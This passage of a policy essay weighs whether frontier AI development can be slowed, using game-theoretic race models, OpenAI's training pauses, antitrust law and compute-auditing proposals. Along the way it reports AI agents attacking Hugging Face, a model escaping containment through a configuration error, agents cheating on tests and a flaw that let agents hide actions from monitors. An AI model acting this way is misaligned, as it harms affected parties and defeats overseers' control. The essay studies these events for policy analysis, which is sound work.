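The investigation at OpenAI supports him and shows how long this work takes. OpenAI first invited Wijk and colleagues for two days, then let them return twice, and their understanding of the attack changed substantially on each return visit. Most of the transcripts were very long, often millions of tokens (the fragments of text that a model processes). The investigators could not read them all, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which made mistakes that nobody noticed for some time. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models under investigation.

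They still did not find out how the behaviour arose in training or how to correct it, since both questions were outside the agreed scope. A developer would want the answers before training a more capable successor. Anthropic also hurried its first search for incidents because it wanted to disclose them quickly, and that scan missed the transcripts that contained the fourth.

One good objection to Amodei's argument is that research on current models may not apply to future ones. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that capabilities and tendencies "might change suddenly with scale". If they do, researchers could learn less from an extra year with current models than Amodei hopes. But sudden changes would also be a reason to increase scale in smaller steps and examine each model before training the next.

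The other objection is that better models make better research assistants. Wijk and colleagues say their investigation would have been completely infeasible in the time available without AI, and a more reliable assistant would have made fewer of the errors that troubled them. A slowdown would delay such an assistant and so slow safety research, which makes a long halt less attractive than a short one. The delay would matter less if developers could use a new model for safety work while limiting its use in building the next one.

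All this assumes that developers would spend the time on safety, and that rivals would not simply use it to catch up.

### The cost of waiting

Amodei takes the harm from delay seriously. He believes AI could cure most major diseases in the next 5–10 years, and his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If slowing AI by a year delayed those cures by a year, a great many people would die who could have lived.

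A pause might well delay cures by less than it delays models. A drug has to go through clinical trials whichever model helped to design it, and scientists could keep using the models they already have. But some cures may depend on models much more capable than today's, and those cures could arrive a full year late.

Cannon-Brookes spoke about more ordinary benefits, efficiency and productivity, but The News International gives no figures for either. His company, Atlassian, has published some. In *‘ROI is an outcome’*, Dina (2026) reports that Avani Prabhakar, Atlassian's head of personnel, said one AI "super user" raises a team's use of AI by 56%. She also said that software that gives an AI system a company's context had cut the system's token use by 48%. The first figure measures how much people use AI and the second how many tokens the AI system uses, so a team could improve on both without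 finishing more work.

Surveys suggest that AI has brought real gains to some companies, but that gains are hard to find at most. In McKinsey's August 2026 survey, *The state of AI in 2026*, 37% of companies reported any effect of AI on operating profit, and that share had not grown. Profit is an imperfect measure because companies may pass the benefit on to customers as lower prices when they compete, but a large and general rise in productivity should be easier to see. Use of AI is also still uneven. Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work*, from November 2026, reported that 16% of American employees use AI at work every day, while 53% use it at least a few times a year.

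Atlassian's own case is hard to interpret. When it announced its layoffs in March, the Melbourne Institute's *Atlassian hits the AI wall* asked whether AI was bringing genuine productivity gains or mainly economic rent, which is income a company earns from its market position without producing anything more. AI lets Atlassian make its products with fewer people, which looks like a productivity gain. But its share price had fallen about 80% from its peak, and the institute thought investors were worried that customers would use AI to build their own software, which could raise productivity while badly hurting Atlassian.

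Better models could still bring benefits. Companies may need years to reorganize their work around AI, and a more reliable model might remove some of the obstacles. But the surveys fit Cannon-Brookes's remark that most people do only basic things with AI, so businesses could still gain a good deal during a pause from the models they already have. For this kind of benefit, at least, the cost of a short delay looks small compared with hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

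### Would something cheaper do?

Cannon-Brookes is most likely to be right if some less drastic measure would work as well as a slowdown. Several of the accidents had fairly simple causes. OpenAI could remove the impossible tasks from its tests and separate its agents properly, and AISI has already stopped giving models internet access by default in its cyber tests. Vaid found that warnings also reduced cheating. With one cheater and no warning, 61 of 80 agents cheated, but only 12 did after an honest agent posted a warning, and 2 after a second.

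But people have to get these precautions right every time, and they haven't. OpenAI's isolation failed, a configuration error connected Claude to the internet, and AISI, which specializes in such tests, accidentally gave Astra a head start. More capable agents will be better at finding whatever mistakes remain. Vaid's warnings also worked much less well once the record had marked a cheat as accepted. In that case, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning.

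Governments could instead require developers to test models before releasing them, as Anthropic's public policy chief has proposed. That would help with products that the public can use, but it would come too late for a model that can do damage while still inside the company. The model that mainly drove the July attack was an internal prototype that OpenAI did not intend to release, according to the company's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, so a test before release would not have prevented the attack.

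A developer can also hold back a single model. In August OpenAI said it would slow the development of Astra because of cybersecurity concerns, as Berkowitz noted. This disrupts much less than an industry-wide pause, since other work continues and the delay can end once the developer has dealt with the concern. In his November essay, Amodei proposed more general measures, including speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, but he still rejected a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable".

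The evidence roughly supports Amodei's position. METR could not confidently rule out misalignment in Anthropic's July models, and was reassured mainly by their limited abilities. A developer in that position, about to train a model that can do far more damage, needs time to find out whether the model is safe. Better isolation and monitoring would shorten the wait, but it is hard to see how they could replace it. The evidence doesn't show that everyone must stop training more capable models, and a general pause would give up the benefits of models that may be safe.

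## If some developers slowed down, would others carry on?

Slowing down gains time for safety work only if rivals don't use that time to catch up. Mike Cannon-Brookes expects that they would, and The News International gives his reason in a single sentence about competition between countries. Written out in full, the argument would go roughly like this:

1. Countries are competing to lead in AI.
2. A country in such a competition will keep developing AI for as long as its rivals might.
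3. No single company can end the competition by slowing down.
4. So AI development will continue whatever any single company does.
5. So nobody can slow it down.

The News International's paraphrase stops at line 4. The remark beneath Moore's headline, "There's nothing that we can do", would mean line 5 if "we" is everyone. Line 5 doesn't follow from line 4. No single chemical company could have saved the ozone layer by giving up the gases that were destroying it, but governments phased those gases out together under the Montreal Protocol. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) lists that treaty and the Soviet-American limits on nuclear arms as cases in which rivals agreed on restraint and could check each other's compliance.

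To reach line 5, Cannon-Brookes would need to add that countries cannot agree to slow down or would not keep to an agreement. Whether that is true depends on line 2, which depends on what a country gains by racing when its rival has slowed.

### Two payoff tables

Suppose two countries, A and B, each choose whether to slow down or race. The numbers below measure how good each outcome is for each country, with A's number first.

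| | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A slows | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A races | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B slows, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by slowing. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by slowing. So A does better by racing whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both race and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by slowing. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and in it an unenforced promise to slow down is worthless because each side gains by breaking it.

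Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, describe this as the view behind the case for racing to artificial general intelligence (AGI), and they reject it. They think racing is more dangerous than its supporters assume, that winning may bring smaller benefits than they assume, and that racing makes opponents more likely to race too.

Now suppose that a country racing alone may cause an accident that hurts everyone, including itself, so that it gets 2 instead of 4.

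| | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A slows | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| A races | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

A now does better by matching whatever B does, so both slowing and both racing are stable, and A's choice depends on what it expects of B. Let *p* be the chance that B slows. Slowing is worth 3*p* to A on average, and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*, so slowing is better whenever *p* is more than one half. In the prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, racing is worth 1 + 3*p*, which is more than 3*p* however likely B is to slow.

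Game theorists call the version with the accident a trust game, or a stag hunt. If that version is accurate, "others will carry on anyway" is partly a self-fulfilling prophecy, because a country that believes this will race, which gives the other country a reason to race too. Cannon-Brookes's argument depends on the situation being a prisoner's dilemma instead.

### Which table fits?

Even a small chance of an accident can make racing alone less attractive. Suppose winning alone is worth 4 if nothing goes wrong, but there is a 10% chance of an accident, which would be worth −16 to the winner. Then racing alone is worth 0.9 × 4 − 0.1 × 16 = 2 on average. A smaller prize for winning would have a similar effect.

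But governments act on the danger they perceive, and they may badly want to win. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable. So two governments could be in a trust game but behave as if they were in a prisoner's dilemma.

Another, more technical objection comes from the model in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), where a catastrophe that hits everyone drops out of each competitor's calculation, so fear of it doesn't deter racing. That makes sense if a developer's rival is going to race anyway, since the developer would suffer from the rival's accident whether or not it raced too. It makes much less sense if the rival would slow down, because then the developer's own racing creates the danger. So this is a good objection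 to slowing down alone but a weak one to slowing down together.

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), pairs of participants repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development without knowing when the race would end. Early momentum, the opponent's behaviour and fear of falling behind led to unsafe choices, not just a taste for risk. People who respond to their opponents this way can presumably respond to restraint too, although the experiment did not test governments.

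### "Racing to the Precipice"

The payoff tables leave out how much safety a competitor gives up to win. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) calculates this for a race between *n* teams to build the first powerful AI.

Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. A team gets 1 for winning safely, 0 after a disaster, and 1 − *e* if another team wins safely, where *e* is the enmity between teams. When *e* is 1, a team finds a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster.

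Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety by a tiny amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*, and winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e*. The expected loss is *ε*/*n*, the extra chance of disaster in cases where the team would have won anyway. Teams cut safety until the expected gain and loss are equal, at *s* = *μ*/(*en*), or take full precautions if *μ*/(*en*) is 1 or more.

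With two teams, full enmity (*e* = 1) and *μ* = 1, each team chooses a safety level of one half, and the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams, the chance is 80%. But if the two teams mind losing only half as much (*e* = 0.5), they take every precaution and the risk disappears. A larger *μ* also makes the race safer, because skill matters more and teams gain less by cutting corners.

Surprisingly, disaster becomes more likely when the teams know more about their capabilities. If the two bitter rivals each know their own capability, or both teams' capabilities, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67%. A team that knows it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, has more reason to skimp on precautions.

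So even in a model built to show how races go wrong, the amount of recklessness depends on how many competitors there are and how much they hate losing to one another. Armstrong and colleagues also make two assumptions that favour racing. The teams choose their safety level once and can't respond to what others do, and at full enmity losing to a rival is as bad as a disaster. The second assumption is hard to accept if the disaster could kill everyone.

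### When losing control is worse than losing the race

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, drop the assumption about how bad a disaster can be. In their model, two states compete to build superintelligence, and each either pauses to make its work fully safe or races. Racing improves a state's chance of winning, but a winner that raced has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe. In a catastrophe, each state loses *C*, which can be much larger than 1, the value of winning safely.

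Roussel and colleagues' formulas can be applied to two equally capable states in a winner-takes-all contest that small advantages usually decide. Both states race if *C* is below about 1.6. Between about 1.6 and 8.9, they are in a trust game, where each will pause if it expects the other to. Above 8.9, each would pause even if the other raced. The thresholds drop to about 0.8 and 5.9 if the winner's advantage falls by 30%. Greater uncertainty about who would win lowers them too.

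A state that thought losing control of superintelligence could mean human extinction would surely put *C* well above 1.6, but it is unclear whether governments think that. Roussel and colleagues argue that the perceived cost has been rising since 2023, though they accept that competition still dominates. They cite open letters, opinion polls, safety summits and new government institutes, but much of this evidence is American or British, and a poll of Americans is a poor guide to opinion in Beijing.

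In their model, a lead makes the leading country more willing to pause, since it will probably win anyway, but makes the follower less willing, because racing is its only real chance of winning. The leader may then pause while the follower races.

The states in this model can only pause or race, so it cannot represent the kind of pacing that Dario Amodei proposed. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) presents a model that can. In it, two firms can change speed at any moment, while safety knowledge advances at a steady, slower rate. If the leading firm's capability gets ahead of that knowledge, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

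Racing is the only stable outcome when that danger is low, while pacing is stable and all-out racing isn't when it is high. In between, either can last. Both firms may keep to a safe speed because each knows that if it starts racing, the other will too. So rivalry can sustain a slowdown without government involvement. Fudenberg and Koh had profit-seeking firms in mind, but think their results might also apply to the United States and China.

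Fudenberg and Koh find that secrecy makes pacing harder, because a firm that hides its new models for longer can build a bigger lead before its rival reacts. This seems to contradict Armstrong and colleagues, who saw danger in rivals' knowledge of each other's progress. The difference is that the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model can respond to what they learn. Real developers can too, which is a reason to let rivals see each other's progress, if anyone can find a way to inspect it.

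### One careful developer

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three competing labs during the period between AI that automates machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, if the labs race, this period lasts 18 months and the chance of a catastrophe is 75%. If they follow a common rule chosen to suit them all, it lasts 69 months and the chance falls to about 4%.

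If only one lab adopts the slower pace, its rivals slow down only partly, and the industry gets much less of the benefit. The 18 months and the 75% are assumptions borrowed from the AI Futures Project, so the exact figures don't mean much. But the pattern supports Cannon-Brookes's argument up to line 4 and counts against line 5, because the companies achieve a great deal when one rule covers them all.

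On 29 September, about a week before Cannon-Brookes spoke, the chipmaker Nvidia and five AI developers, including Meta, agreed to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and audits. It sets no penalties and no limit on speed, so Gan doesn't expect it to slow the AI race.

Meta is a useful test of how far restraint extends. Its chief scientist signed the employees' letter in July, but it was not among the four developers whose heads backed pacing on 12 September. *Fortune* reported on 13 October that Meta's Muse models had reached the frontier. Meta presumably did most of that work before Amodei's essay appeared, so the models' progress isn't good evidence that it ignored him. A better test will be whether Meta ever holds back a finished model while rivals release theirs.

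Meta's arrival means that one more company has to agree before the American frontier slows. It also makes the usual argument about China incomplete, because if Anthropic alone waited three months, the first company to overtake it would very likely be American. But the United States government could bind Meta with an ordinary law, which it could not do to a developer in Beijing.

### The lead as a budget of time

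Amodei responds to the competition argument by saying that American companies have room to slow down a little. In a passage quoted by Berkowitz, he wrote that pacing "will be limited by the lead that U.S. companies have over authoritarian regimes". On this view, American developers can use the time their lead gives them to work on safety.

Developers of proprietary models have a lead of only a few months to use up if they slow down. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured how long open-weight models take to reach scores that proprietary ones reached earlier. On 3 December, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese developer Moonshot, was 93 days behind. Amazon's Ergo, an American model, was 177 days behind. Epoch AI, a research group, found an average lag of four months since January 2026 on its index of capability.

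How far open-weight models lag behind the leading ones depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?* compares models on 17 benchmarks and puts the lag at 4–6 months on public tests and 8–10 months on private ones. Private tests are probably the better guide, because developers can't tune a model to questions they haven't seen. In cybersecurity, Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, from October 2026, puts the lag at 6–7 months. The gap can look smaller when measured in points. When Kimi K3.1 Pro came out in October, it scored 55 on the Artificial Analysis index and the top model scored 58 (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*).

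Suppose the American developers all finish a powerful new model and wait 90 days, the upper end of a range Amodei suggested in November, before using it to build the next. If they start 93 days ahead and Chinese developers keep up their previous speed, the wait would cut the American lead to three days. A second 90-day wait would put the Americans 87 days behind. In cybersecurity, the ability that worries Amodei most, a single wait would use up half the lead or slightly less.

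This calculation needs two corrections. The first is for unreleased models, because Raschka's figures compare only released ones. If the best American models are two months ahead of the released ones, the real lead is five months, and a three-month wait would leave a lead of two. But Chinese developers have unreleased models as well. Moonshot was selling access to Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October and promised to publish the weights by 4 November, so the model was working before its weights were public. Outsiders don't know how far ahead either side's unreleased models are, but if both sides have two months of unreleased progress, the lead is back to three months.

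The second correction accounts for what followers learn from the leader. They can study its published methods or train their own models on its models' answers (distillation). In Gan's model of two countries, a follower advances partly through its own research and partly by learning from the leader. If the leader stops, the follower has less left to learn as it catches up, so it slows down.

A simple version of the model gives the time a stopped leader stays ahead as

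lead × (1 + *u*) × ln(1 + *u*) / *u*,

where *u* is the follower's progress from learning divided by its progress from its own research, at the moment the leader stops. If four-fifths of the progress comes from learning, *u* is 4 and the lead lasts about twice as long as it appears to. Three months become six, and a 90-day wait uses only half of them. If the follower learns almost nothing from the leader, *u* is close to zero and the original calculation stands.

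The leader still loses ground by waiting. With *u* at 4, only about 30% of the original gap in capability would remain after 90 days. And the follower slows down only if the leader stops supplying things to learn from. If a company paused training but kept releasing models it had already trained, its rivals could keep learning from them.

Nobody has measured the four-fifths figure. Gan got a similar figure by assuming, as the AI Futures Project does, that a follower six months behind would need about 12 months, double the original lead, to catch a leader that had stopped.

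There is also little public evidence on distillation. American developers have accused Chinese ones of relying on it, and have strengthened their defences against it. Chinese developers then went more than two months without releasing a major new model, which some people took as an admission, according to the Chinese commentator 佘 (2026) in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*. 佘 considers Kimi K3.1 Pro, which ended that gap, the clearest counterexample to the accusation. It is a rather weak one, because Moonshot made the model by further training its earlier Kimi K3, so it could still have benefited from anything K3 had learned from American models.

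### What Chinese developers and officials have said

The day after Amodei's essay appeared, Berkowitz wrote that "no one in China" was having the same "we'd-better-stop moment". Eddie Wu, the chief executive of Alibaba, has announced a roadmap to superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment. Opponents of a ban on superintelligence cite this as proof that a ban would give China the advantage.

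佘 is scornful of the American calls to slow down. OpenAI released two models in September and Anthropic one, and Google followed in October, so in his view the companies asking for a slowdown were taking turns at the top of the rankings. The trust game must look unpromising from China, because a country in that game should slow only if it expects its rival to slow, and China has watched American companies talk about slowing while they keep releasing models.

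Amodei's plan may not reassure Chinese officials either. He says coordinated pacing would give developers time without sacrificing "commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". That is a good way to build support for the plan in Washington, but Chinese officials could easily hear it as a promise that the United States will slow down only as far as it can while still winning.

Chinese developers do take some precautions. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that Moonshot measured the model's ability to write working exploits and deliberately reduced it before releasing the weights. This limits one dangerous ability and doesn't slow development in general. But it suggests that at least one Chinese developer worries about what its models could do in the wrong hands, and a shared worry is what separates a trust game from a prisoner's dilemma. However, Stanciuc reports that Atlassian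 runs no Chinese models in production because its customers object to them.

China's government has also acknowledged the danger. In 2023 it was one of 28 governments that signed the Bletchley Declaration, which raised concerns about catastrophic risks from the most capable models but did not commit anyone to slow down.

### Chips

The United States has restricted exports of the most advanced AI chips to China since 2022, and one argument for the restrictions is that they help preserve the US lead. In Gan's example, a follower that needs 12 months to catch a stopped leader would need only 4.4 months if it had as much computing power as the leader. A follower can close most of the gap by learning from the leader's models, but it has to close the rest with its own research, which requires chips.

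Gan compares two imaginary followers, so the comparison doesn't measure what the controls have achieved. 佘 admits that Chinese developers are short of computing power and money, but says that Kimi K3 cut the lag from more than a year to about four months. The controls evidently did not stop the lead from shrinking. It might have shrunk faster without them, but nobody can observe how fast Chinese developers would have moved with all the chips they wanted.

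By keeping China short of chips, the controls might also make a joint slowdown harder to negotiate but more likely to last if one were agreed. In the model of Roussel and colleagues, a follower that is further behind is less willing to pause. In Gan's model, when two countries are closely matched, each has less time to respond if the other secretly starts racing again, so a wider gap makes an agreement easier to keep.

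## Who could enforce a slowdown, and how would it be checked?

Mike Cannon-Brookes told journalists that the pace of AI was "out of our hands anyway", but he didn't say who controls it. OpenAI, a leading AI developer, is an obvious candidate, because it had stopped some of its most important training twice since the summer. It restarted on 1 October but apparently did not announce this until the 23rd. So as far as most people in Amsterdam knew when he spoke that week, OpenAI still had its most capable models on pause.

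### OpenAI's two pauses

The first pause lasted two weeks. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026), the company stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. Reinforcement learning is a later stage of training, in which developers reward a model for completing tasks. OpenAI paused it because its agents had attacked Hugging Face in July and because early evidence suggested that Astra, then unreleased, had reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability in the company's risk framework.

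This pause was much narrower than the one the Future of Life Institute had asked for in 2023. Other research continued, and customers kept using OpenAI's products. But some restrictions lasted longer than the two weeks. Right after the attack, OpenAI had stopped its frontier models from running in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. Staff then decided job by job what could restart. In mid-August, many Astra jobs and OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run were still on hold.

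OpenAI wrote that the new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". Its new monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the model activity it covers. When the monitors flag a serious breach, staff are expected to pause the job unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. The monitors rely partly on a model's written reasoning, but Fortune (2026) pointed out that this isn't always an accurate guide to the model's goals. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, so the pause evidently didn't delay its main product for long.

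The second pause followed an accident on 20 September. An internal research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and OpenAI's kill switch failed, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). OpenAI stopped training its most capable models for 11 days, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026). Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI used the pause to have teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and that it fixed the previously unknown flaws they found before it resumed training.

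OpenAI now runs frontier training without an internet connection. A job stops automatically if monitors detect that a model has reached the internet, and staff can halt a research job's output within 35 seconds of giving the order, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). This usefully repairs a kill switch that had failed, but the 35 seconds don't include the time staff take to decide to stop a job.

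During the second pause, OpenAI also argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a safety case, an evidence-based argument like those used in the aviation and nuclear industries. OpenAI calls that an "aspirational north star", which falls short of a promise to stop a run that lacks one.

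The two pauses are good evidence that one developer can stop training at short notice and stay in business, but much weaker evidence about an industry-wide slowdown. Both were short, and no rival had to join in. Both also followed OpenAI's own accidents, and a board will accept a halt more easily when something has just gone wrong.

OpenAI also decided for itself when it was ready to restart. In a pilot review earlier that year, METR and Redwood Research had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI told the two groups it had patched all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but Reuters reported that the groups had not verified the fixes.

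Anthropic has since done something closer to what a slowdown would require. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that the company postponed training its next model from November to January to improve its security and alignment work, and that Dario Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the delay. Nobody outside Anthropic could have forced this delay or could stop the company from starting before January.

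### Why rivals can't simply agree

At an OpenAI staff meeting in September, Sam Altman discussed coordinating a voluntary pause with rival developers. Such an agreement might be illegal, and Siddiqui (2026) noted in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that it might also be difficult to reach.

The Sherman Act, the main American competition law, forbids competitors from making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat an agreement to limit output as one of the clearest violations. A convicted company can be fined up to $100 million, and a convicted executive can be sentenced to up to ten years in prison. If OpenAI, Anthropic and Google agreed to hold back better models for three months, a prosecutor could describe that as an agreement to limit output.

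Good intentions are a poor defence against an antitrust claim. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association had barred its members from bidding against one another on price, and argued that cheap bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected this argument, saying that if competition endangered the public in some industry, it was up to Congress, not the engineers, to make an exception. AI developers who agreed to slow down could make a similar argument about unsafe models, and would risk the same answer.

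Some kinds of cooperation are legally safer. Companies may lobby together for a law that would slow them all down. They can usually agree on technical standards, such as a common safety test, provided the standard isn't a way to shut out competitors. Each company can also decide on its own to slow down. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed in November that developers individually adopt "common limits" and not cross each one until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. But if several companies announced the same limit in the same month, a prosecutor might still ask what they had said to one another beforehand.

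The government can also give companies a defence against competition claims if they join a voluntary agreement it sponsors under the Defense Production Act of 1950. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used this power in 2020 to let medical suppliers coordinate during the pandemic. No such agreement exists for pacing AI, and developers can't create one without the administration, so a joint slowdown is partly outside their control.

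### Amodei's five principles

In his second essay, published on 30 November, Amodei set out five elements that he thinks a federal law should contain. Stanton summarises them:

1. **Risk assessments.** A company would assess the risks each time it began training a new frontier model or using one internally. It would also have to disclose serious incidents.
2. **Testing.** Government agencies, or organisations they license, would test frontier models for dangers such as hacking, biological weapons and loss of control. The government could block a release, and could also block training or internal use.
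3. **Embedded evaluators.** Every frontier developer would have to admit them, not just those that volunteer.
4. **A speed limit on self-improvement.** After training a much more capable model, a company might have to wait before using it to improve future models. Amodei suggests perhaps 60 to 90 days.
5. **Pacing.** The law would moderate how fast capabilities advance across the whole industry.

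The power to block training is the most important addition to the September essay. The main model behind the attack on Hugging Face was an internal prototype, so a regulator who could only block releases would have had no release to block.

The fifth principle would set the industry's speed, but it is the vaguest. The essay is only an early outline, and Stanton's summary gives no rate for the fifth principle and no way to measure one. The fourth is more definite, and Anthropic already follows a version of it. After training each model, the company waits 14 days before letting the model do research aimed at improving its successors. That is less than a quarter of the shortest wait Amodei suggests for everyone, which may show how far a company will go while its competitors don't have to do the same.

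Amodei wants a federal law to mainly set a minimum, so that states could go further in most areas, and he doesn't want compliance to protect companies from lawsuits over harm they cause carelessly. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) strongly agrees on both points, although he considers Anthropic's best practices woefully inadequate.

Like the employees who signed the July letter, Amodei treats rivalry as a reason for governments to act. He writes that even if most frontier companies behave safely, "all it takes is the defection of one company" to endanger the public.

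### What the states require

Three American states have passed laws regulating large frontier AI developers. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers to publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents within 15 days, and it protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and gives them 72 hours to report an incident, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). A similar law in Illinois takes effect at the same time. It is the first to require annual independent audits, beginning in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

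None of these laws limits how fast a company can develop AI or requires it to wait between models. They mainly require companies to write down their own rules and report serious incidents to the state. A company whose rules allow very fast development could comply fully without slowing down. New York's fine for a first violation is at most $1 million, or 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company the law covers.

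The laws could still help to enforce a slowdown. A state can hold a company to the framework it has published, and an engineer who knows that a pause is a sham is more likely to report it if the company can't punish her. But the risk process in OpenAI's governance framework, which the company wrote to satisfy California's law and the European Union's AI Act, applies to models it has released and only in some cases to models it uses internally.

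### The president and Congress

A federal law would need President Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto, and his position has been unclear. On 14 September, two days after Amodei's first essay, he called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported in *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026). On 4 October he announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force'* (2026).

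By early November Trump was saying "I don't mind guardrails", so long as they did not leave the United States far behind China (Reuters, *Trump says AI risks can be managed*, 2026). On 19 November he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", though he also said that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management (Bloomberg, *Trump warns against robust regulations*, 2026).

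These statements are less contradictory than they sound, because Trump has become more willing to admit that AI carries risks but has consistently resisted strict rules that might slow American companies. The White House has also agreed with China on a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed, but the hotline doesn't limit what either government builds.

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and take control in January. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton that Democrats would try to regulate AI but that the administration would veto anything they passed. Overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each house, and Cohen thinks a bipartisan approach is possible but unlikely. Shobita Parthasarathy of the University of Michigan is more hopeful because she believes Republicans have seen how their inaction hurt them.

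The United States government could impose a slowdown on its own companies, but at the moment it probably won't. If Cannon-Brookes had said that, his claim would have been well supported. "Nothing that we can do" is a stronger claim, and an election result or a worse accident could prove it wrong.

### Paris and the United Nations

On 9 November, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised to use outside testing "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). The phrase "where appropriate" lets a signatory decide against testing.

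The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Together, the two governments have authority over nearly all the world's frontier developers, so even a much stricter text would have had little effect on the pace of development.

Two weeks later António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight. Al Jazeera reported his appeal in *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). The appeal includes the two governments that were missing in Paris, but a secretary-general can't compel anyone to negotiate, and the United States and China can each veto any binding measures in the Security Council. A year is also a long time at the present pace of AI development, at least four times as long as the wait Amodei proposes between generations of models.

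### Inspectors inside the company

If governments did set a limit, somebody would have to check that companies kept to it. Amodei proposes using embedded evaluators and says Anthropic has begun working with some. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that they monitor how much AI research AI does itself, how well people oversee the company's agents, and how the company divides up its computing power.

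Computing power is probably the easiest of these to turn into a rule. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, explain how it might work:

1. The company logs every job that runs on its chips, including who started it, how long it ran, and which code, data or model it used.
2. The company converts the hours on different chips into a common unit and sorts the jobs by whether they could make its models more capable.
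3. It publishes the totals, perhaps every two weeks, along with descriptions of about 30 randomly chosen projects that it put in the harmless category.
4. An independent auditor checks the published figures.

A government could then cap the share that goes to making models more capable. In one of their examples, that share falls from 64% to about 20%, while the share that serves customers rises from 19% to 51%. Customers of existing models might even get faster service. In a post introducing the scheme, Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a cap of 15% from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, a runaway form of recursive self-improvement, by a year. They think a year would probably not be enough to prevent an AI takeover, and want governments to use the time to negotiate something more durable.

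Dean and Larsen admit that a company could cheat the basic version of these checks. It might rent chips elsewhere and leave them out of the log, or mislabel its capabilities research. Some customers also have agreements under which the developer keeps no record of their conversations, so an auditor can't read what the chips serving them were doing. Dean and Larsen think auditors could limit the error to about 6% with extra measures.

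Relabelling is especially hard to prevent because some research, such as finding a better way to make a model follow instructions, is useful for both safety and capabilities. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, would count doubtful cases as capabilities work, because missing a real advance is worse than delaying a harmless project. The simplest rule would count everything an AI company does as capabilities work, but the company could then no longer shift its chips to safety research.

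### Counting chips and inspecting data centres

It is hard to imagine OpenAI giving Chinese inspectors the access of an employee, or Moonshot giving it to Americans. Researchers who study agreements between rival countries therefore tend to start with the hardware. Chips are easier to track than ideas because frontier training needs thousands of specialised ones, and only a few companies can make the most advanced.

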